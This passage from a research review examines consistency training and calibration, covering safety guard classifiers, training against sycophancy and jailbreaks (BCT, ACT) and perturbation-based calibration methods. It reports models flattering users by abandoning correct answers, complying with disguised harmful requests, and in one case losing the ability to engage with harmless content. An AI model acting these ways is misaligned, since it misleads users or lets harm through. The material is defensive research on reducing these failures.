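Combining training with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards. The exception is the smaller Granite Guardian, for which every intervention made calibration worse. But the comparison puts temperature scaling alone at a disadvantage, because Pinneri and Louizos capped the temperature at 5, and the original versions of both Llama Guards and both ShieldGemmas reached the cap. After training, the fitted temperatures for the Llama Guards were only 2.8 and 3.2. Some of the combination's benefit may therefore come from training reducing overconfidence that a higher temperature would have corrected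 without training.

ShieldGemma could have a low ECE on this benchmark and still be useless as a guard. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that 57.3% of the answers in the 30,207-pair version are unsafe, so a guard that always answered "unsafe" would be more accurate than either ShieldGemma model. If the temperature were raised without limit, the confidence of every ShieldGemma answer would approach 50%, and the smaller model's ECE would be only about 2%.

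Some of the Granite Guardians' measured miscalibration may also be due to wrong or debatable labels. In the smaller version of the dataset, a single crowdworker labelled each pair, and in the larger one, crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe only 81.7% of the time. The models' accuracy is already close to that rate.

### The claimed two-way link

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that consistency and calibration influence each other, because consistency training lowers ECE and temperature scaling lowers flip rates. Their own evidence contradicts the second claim. Temperature scaling leaves the verdicts the same and changes only the flip rates within the three score ranges, and it raised the average of those rates for both Granite Guardians.

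The first half has some support, but comparing the three targets helps test it. If agreement between paraphrases produced calibration, the mean target should do well, since it often gave the fewest flips. But its average ECE was 27.3%, the same as without training. The median target raised ECE to 28.7%, and only the skew-aware target lowered it, to 24.2%. Calibration evidently depends more on the target's value than on how closely the scores agree.

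The results for individual models are similar. Flip rates on the unsafe side of 0.5 fell for both Granite Guardians, while their ECE rose. The smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate on that side nearly halved, but its ECE fell by only 12%.

The study also takes the gain in accuracy as proof that the models learned better internal representations, because no rescaling of probabilities could change the answers. That is true of temperature scaling, but adding a constant to the logit could also change answers without any new representation. The F1 scores hint at such a shift. If "safe" is the positive class and 42.7% of the test answers are safe, the larger Llama Guard caught about 55% of unsafe answers before training and 61% afterwards, while the share of safe answers it passed fell from about 96% to 93%. A stricter threshold would have a similar effect. The study lacks a baseline guard with both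 a fitted temperature and a fitted constant.

Moving a guard's threshold can make it miss more harmful requests, as Punjabi found with five guards in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt, based on its paraphrases, brought false alarms on harmless content to between 11% and 23%, but detection of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

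Six models from three families on one benchmark are also too few to establish a general link. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 32.3% for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails responses and 11.1% on responses from another benchmark, WildGuardMix. A method that lowers confidence could therefore improve calibration on BeaverTails but worsen it on WildGuardMix. Their BeaverTails figure is almost 7 points higher than the one in *Guarding the Meaning*, a difference nearly as large as the improvement from training.

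Temperature scaling can also be less effective when the data changes. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on a different dataset, Llama Guard 3's ECE on BeaverTails fell only from 32.3% to 31.2%. The much larger reductions in *Guarding the Meaning* probably depend on validation data that resembles the test data. Consistency training needs no labels, which is an advantage for operators who have none from their own setting.

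### Adding a labelled loss

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related experiment on reward models, which score the quality of a response and help to train other language models. They kept the labelled loss and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original. They also included a control that the guard study lacks, another model trained on the paraphrases by ordinary data augmentation.

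Their benchmark alters prompts and responses in 28 ways, such as adding typos, that should leave the ranking of two responses unchanged. Most of these alterations were not used in training. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks the better response first.

| Category | Original inputs: standard | Original inputs: augmentation | Original inputs: penalty | Altered inputs: standard | Altered inputs: augmentation | Altered inputs: penalty |
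|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

Compared with augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy on altered inputs by 0.5 to 3.1 points and lowered it on original inputs by 0.3 to 2.5. The guard study gives weaker evidence that the effect of a consistency term can carry over from paraphrases to other changes, including typos. Neither accuracy change bears directly on calibration, because the benchmark tests rankings and not probabilities.

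Safety, the category closest to a guard's task, is the exception. There, the penalty made the model less accurate than the standard model on both original and altered inputs. It reduced the loss of accuracy under alteration from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because it lowered accuracy more on the original inputs, so the smaller loss does not indicate better robustness.

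## Language models trained to answer altered prompts as they answer clean ones

A chatbot may abandon a correct answer because the user hints at a different one, a tendency called sycophancy. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to answer a prompt with such a hint as it answered the same prompt without it. BCT makes models much harder to sway, but it can at best give them the calibration that the starting model already had on clean prompts. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and lower its confidence when a hint changes its answer.

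### Training on the model's own clean answer

BCT has three steps:

1. The starting model answers a clean question, usually with written reasoning.
2. A program adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a remark that the user prefers answer A.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the response from step 1 to the question from step 2.

The model generates the training responses itself, so nobody has to write or check them. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of bias and tested it on nine kinds across seven question-answering tasks. The rate of biased reasoning fell by 86% for the trained bias on tasks not used in training, and by an average of 37% for the other biases.

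### From sampled text to a KL divergence

BCT has no explicit divergence in its loss, but on average it minimizes one. Let p₀ be the starting model, p_θ the model in training, x the clean prompt, x′ the altered prompt and r a response. If the starting model's responses are sampled at temperature 1, meaning with the probabilities it actually gives them, the average loss is

E[−ln p_θ(r | x′)] = H(p₀(· | x)) + KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x′)).

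The entropy H of the starting model's responses to clean prompts is constant during training, so BCT is a consistency term with a fixed target and no additional loss on labelled data.

The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or word piece), averaged over responses from the starting model. The divergence between the two models' final answers can't be larger than this total. This limit is useful when the model reasons before answering. By the end of its reasoning, the model may give a probability close to 1 to whatever answer it has reached, so the share of sampled responses that reach an answer is a more informative measure of confidence than the probability of the last token.

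A sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the target, as in UDA. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% on the clean prompt. The trained model minimizes its average loss on the altered prompt by giving A 70% if the sampling temperature is 1, 84% if it is 0.5 and 100% if it is 0. Sharpening can also happen at temperature 1, because a model trained many times on a single response per prompt can memorize that response and become nearly certain of it.

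### Matching activations, attention and MLP states

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which matches the model's output text, with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches its internal state. ACT runs the starting model on the clean prompt and records the residual stream, the vector that each token position carries from layer to layer. It then trains the model to produce the same vectors on the altered prompt, with an L2 penalty on the differences. The penalty applies only to the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts.

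The experiments covered four open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sycophancy training data, the user always states a preference for an incorrect answer. The test measures how often the model picks the user's suggested answer on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Accuracy on the unmodified questions shows whether training did any damage. Both BCT and ACT made the models less sycophantic. Fine-tuning on responses from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did strictly worse than BCT, which supports taking the target responses from the model being trained.

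Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests. BCT lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT was less effective, but it rarely made a model refuse harmless requests. For this training, they kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. This filter is another form of sharpening. If a model refuses a plain request in eight out of ten samples, only the refusals can enter the training set, so the model is trained to refuse every time.

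BCT and ACT seem to change a model in different ways. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, BCT increased the distance between clean and altered activations, while ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy that BCT minimizes. That cross-entropy is the KL divergence between the response distributions, apart from a constant and any sharpening. So a model can become less sycophantic while its response probabilities barely move closer to those for clean prompts, and a low activation penalty is weak evidence about its confidence.

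Gautam, Shah and colleagues added two methods in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), an ICML workshop paper. Attention consistency training compares attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence that AugMix applies to predictions. MLP consistency training uses the cosine distance between hidden values in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Both methods train a small LoRA adapter and switch it off to run the clean prompt through the starting model.

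The abstract of *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes the new methods as competitive with earlier ones on sycophancy and disguised requests. During training, the losses of the three internal methods fell together, whereas BCT mainly reduced its own loss. Results for other kinds of unwanted behaviour were mixed. MLP training stopped a model from adopting a persona suggested by biographical facts in the prompt, but the model could no longer engage constructively with harmless biographies, a side effect that BCT avoided.

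### The starting model's miscalibration

In their published summaries, all three teams report how often models follow a cue, refuse a request or answer correctly, but none mentions a calibration measure. The loss still allows a prediction about calibration. If the divergence reaches zero, the trained model gives the same answers to altered prompts, with the same confidence, as the starting model gave to clean ones. Because the correct answers are also the same, its ECE on altered prompts equals the starting model's ECE on clean prompts, and there is no labelled loss to lower it further.

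Suppose a model is right on 80% of clean questions with an average confidence of 90%. A misleading cue lowers its accuracy to 60% and its confidence to 88%, so its overconfidence grows from 10 points to 28. Perfect consistency training would restore the clean accuracy and confidence, reducing overconfidence to 10 points. If a sharpened target also raised confidence to 97%, overconfidence would be 17 points.

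The calibration error a model inherits from its clean answers can be large. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) measured average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 20.6% for GPT-4o-Mini and 17.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on three ordinary language tasks. The average for Qwen3 8B on seven tasks was 26.3%. If Qwen3 answered altered prompts exactly as it answers clean ones, its ECE on the altered prompts would also be about 26%.

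But consistency training could make this error easier to correct. In the invented example, the trained model is overconfident by the same 10 points on clean and altered prompts, so a temperature fitted on clean prompts should work on both. Without the training, the same correction would leave the model overconfident by roughly 18 points on prompts with the cue. For this to work, the answer distributions on clean and altered prompts have to agree closely. By Pinsker's inequality, even if they diverge by an average of only 0.005 nats, their average confidence can still differ by up to 5 points.

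Consistency training assumes that the cue carries no information. That is reasonable in a test where the user always prefers a wrong answer, but in ordinary use the person who suggests an answer may know the subject. A well-calibrated model should then give the suggestion some weight, but consistency training teaches the model to ignore it.

### Consistency Calibration

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, turn the proposal that Lane describes into a way to correct a trained classifier without changing its weights. For T slightly altered copies of an input, the new confidence in class k is

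c_k = (number of copies on which class k ranks first) / T.

For example, a network classified a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog as a cat with 99.7% confidence, and temperature scaling lowered this only to 90.3%. When Tao and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the photograph, the network classified 69% of the copies as cats. When they also changed the colours slightly, it classified 50% as cats.

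Running the network on many copies takes a lot of compute, so the default version runs it once and makes 1,000 copies of the logits, each with random noise added. The table gives ECE in percent for this version.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.71 | 1.25 |
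| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 5.61 | 3.61 | 1.66 |

The improvement is clear, but this version doesn't measure how the network reacts to an altered image, because its result depends only on the clean logits, as in temperature scaling. The two methods are closely related. If the noise came from a Gumbel distribution, the shares would approach exactly the softmax probabilities at a temperature equal to the scale of the noise. Tao and colleagues use uniform or Gaussian noise, which gives a slightly different curve from logits to confidence. They attribute the improvement to the gap between the two highest logits. Among predictions with over 99% confidence, this gap is much smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, but the softmax is so flat there that both get nearly the same confidence.

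The comparison probably favours Consistency Calibration somewhat, because its noise type and strength were chosen to give the lowest ECE on validation data, while temperature scaling normally minimizes NLL. Consistency Calibration had a worse NLL than the other methods, probably because a class that never ranks first in 1,000 draws gets a probability of zero, even if it is the true class.

The version that alters the images is more relevant to consistency training. On CIFAR-10, crops and flips lowered the ECE considerably, and mild colour changes lowered it further, below what temperature scaling achieved. With stronger colour changes, accuracy fell and ECE rose sharply, presumably because the network could no longer recognize the objects.

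### CaliDist

CaliDist applies a similar idea to language models that choose between fixed answers. Jawad and Caragea add a distractor to the prompt for each answer the model did not choose. It may be an assertion that some authority favours that answer, a question whether that answer could be right, or a misleading sentence inside the text to be classified. The method then calculates two quantities:

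- μ, the prediction instability, adds up the model's confidence in its new answer over the distractors that changed its answer, and divides by the number of distractors;
- δ, the confidence instability, is the absolute difference between the original confidence and the average confidence with distractors.

The reliability score is (1 − μ) / δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. For example, a model with an original confidence of 0.90 might keep its answer under one distractor, with confidence 0.80, and switch to a new answer under the other, with confidence 0.70. Then μ is 0.35, δ is 0.15 and the score is 4.3. If it keeps its answer under both, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.90, the score is 100. CaliDist rescales each score to a range from 0 to 10, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid curve fitted on 200 labelled examples, and multiplies the original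 confidence by that factor, leaving the answer unchanged.

The formula can give an enormous score to a model that is as easy to distract as possible. This happens when the model switches under both distractors with a confidence of exactly 0.90 each time, because δ is then zero.

The next table gives average ECE in percent on the original prompts. The last column shows the range over the three kinds of distractor.

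| Model | Tasks | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.1–4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 26.3 | 24.1 | 3.8–5.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 3 | 20.6 | – | 2.8–4.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 17.5 | – | 4.3–5.1 |

These reductions are large, but much of the improvement for Qwen3 may have little to do with distraction. Its uncorrected ECE and Brier score are almost equal on every task, as happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer. If Qwen3 is that confident, giving all its answers to a task the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that task, would lower its average Brier score from 26.5% to about 18.4%. CaliDist with assertions lowered it to 17.6%. A constant confidence that doesn't depend on the distractors would therefore achieve about nine tenths of CaliDist's reduction in Brier score, with an ECE close to zero.

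The temperature-scaling baseline for Qwen3 also looks faulty. On a two-class paraphrase task, it lowered the ECE only from 39.5% to 38.8%. A temperature that minimized NLL on similar data should have removed most of that error, so something probably limited the fit, as the cap did in the guard study. For Llama, where temperature scaling evidently worked, CaliDist's Brier score was at most 0.2 points better than the baseline's.

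There is better evidence that distractors help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Jawad and Caragea measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. CaliDist raised Qwen3's AUROC on four tasks from a range of 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78. Lowering every confidence by the same factor would have left AUROC unchanged.

The method improved calibration much less when GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini stated their confidence in words. GPT-4o-Mini's average ECE was 11.9% without CaliDist and between 10.9% and 12.2% with it. In Jawad and Caragea's own table, Qwen3's ECE on HellaSWAG rose from 3.2% to 3.5% with all three kinds of distractor, which contradicts their claim that CaliDist improved the stated confidence of the two open models in every setting.

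### When disagreement adds information

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether disagreement across altered copies of an image helps identify wrong answers once the network's ordinary confidence is known. They altered images in six mild ways, including a 2° rotation and light noise. Their consistency score combines the share of copies on which the network keeps its original answer with the average change in its confidence. They evaluated this score by AUROC and did not convert it into a calibrated probability, so it has no ECE.

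On clean images, the score was worse than plain confidence in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with pretrained features, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence. For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.904, compared with 0.920 for confidence. The score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Their explanation starts from the lead of the top logit over the next one. For an alteration to change the answer, the top logit must lose this entire lead to a rival. Kalita and Singh prove that this can happen only if

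lead ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the vector of changes in the logits. The clean prediction already contains the lead, so disagreement can add information only through the size or direction of Δ. If Δ has no relation to correctness among images with the same clean logits, no score based on disagreement can beat the best score from the clean logits alone. In groups of images with a similar lead, the size of Δ separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.515, hardly better than chance.

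The default version of Consistency Calibration meets this condition exactly, because its noise is unrelated to the image. Its lower ECE must therefore come from converting logits into confidence more accurately, not from new evidence about the answer.

Disagreement did add information when the image itself caused the network's error. Under the four noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, where networks were overconfident by 38 points on average, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit lead. Blurring was the most useful test, probably because it removes some of the noise and so changes answers that depend on it. On images corrupted by blur, however, the score did worse than the logit lead. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine the score with ordinary confidence, which gained 0.13 under noise when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but only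 0.002 when trained on other kinds of corruption.

CaliDist's gains in AUROC don't necessarily conflict with these results. Its distractors are arguments for a particular wrong answer, a much harder test than a slight rotation. Qwen3 is also almost completely certain of its answers, so its confidence leaves more room for improvement than an image network's does.

A stable answer can still be wrong. When Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes, the network recognized only 9% of the test images in those classes, yet it kept its answer for those images under 82% of the alterations.

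### Training the disagreement away

CaliDist's assertions closely resemble the cues that BCT teaches a model to ignore. If BCT succeeded completely, μ and δ would be zero for every question, whether the answer was right or wrong, and CaliDist could only lower all confidences by the same factor. The version of Consistency Calibration that alters images would do worse if training taught a model to ignore those alterations completely. No alteration would change any answer, so every confidence would be 100% and the ECE would equal the error rate.

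Partial success would also remove most of the signal. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a distractor changes 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The table shows what happens if training cuts both rates by 86%, the reduction that Chua and colleagues measured for biased reasoning.

| | Answers that change | Accuracy of those answers | Answers that stay | Accuracy of those answers |
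|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 32% | 78 | 81% |
| After training | 3 | 32% | 97 | 71% |

After training, a change of answer still suggests an error, but it identifies only 2 of the 30 wrong answers, down from 15, because the model now repeats its guesses as consistently as its well-supported answers.

The signal may still be measurable in other ways. Chua and colleagues found an average reduction of 37% for untrained biases, so distractors unlike the training cues would probably still change many answers. Small shifts in confidence may also remain after the answers become stable. If the training used a LoRA adapter, an operator could switch it off and measure the disagreement in the starting model, whose clean answers were the training target. This would require extra runs but would keep both the robust answers and the warning signs.

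Existing experiments bear on the question but don't settle it. Tao and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on random crops and flips, and using its disagreement under those same changes still improved its calibration. But its training used ordinary labels and no consistency term. Kalita and Singh optimized images to mislead a network while keeping its answer stable under their six alterations. When they gave stability a high weight, the AUROC for telling such images from clean ones fell from 0.81 to 0.09, because the optimized images had become more stable than the clean ones. However, only 6% of these attempts still changed the network's answer, and among the optimized images the consistency score still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. The experiment also changed only the images, so it doesn't show the effect of training the network itself to be consistent.

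Jawad and Caragea suggest, as future work, building such signals into training objectives to make models more stable. Neither they, Tao and colleagues, nor Kalita and Singh compare their scores on the same model before and after consistency training. BCT and CaliDist would be convenient to use together for that test, with one set of distractors that matches the training cues and another that does not.
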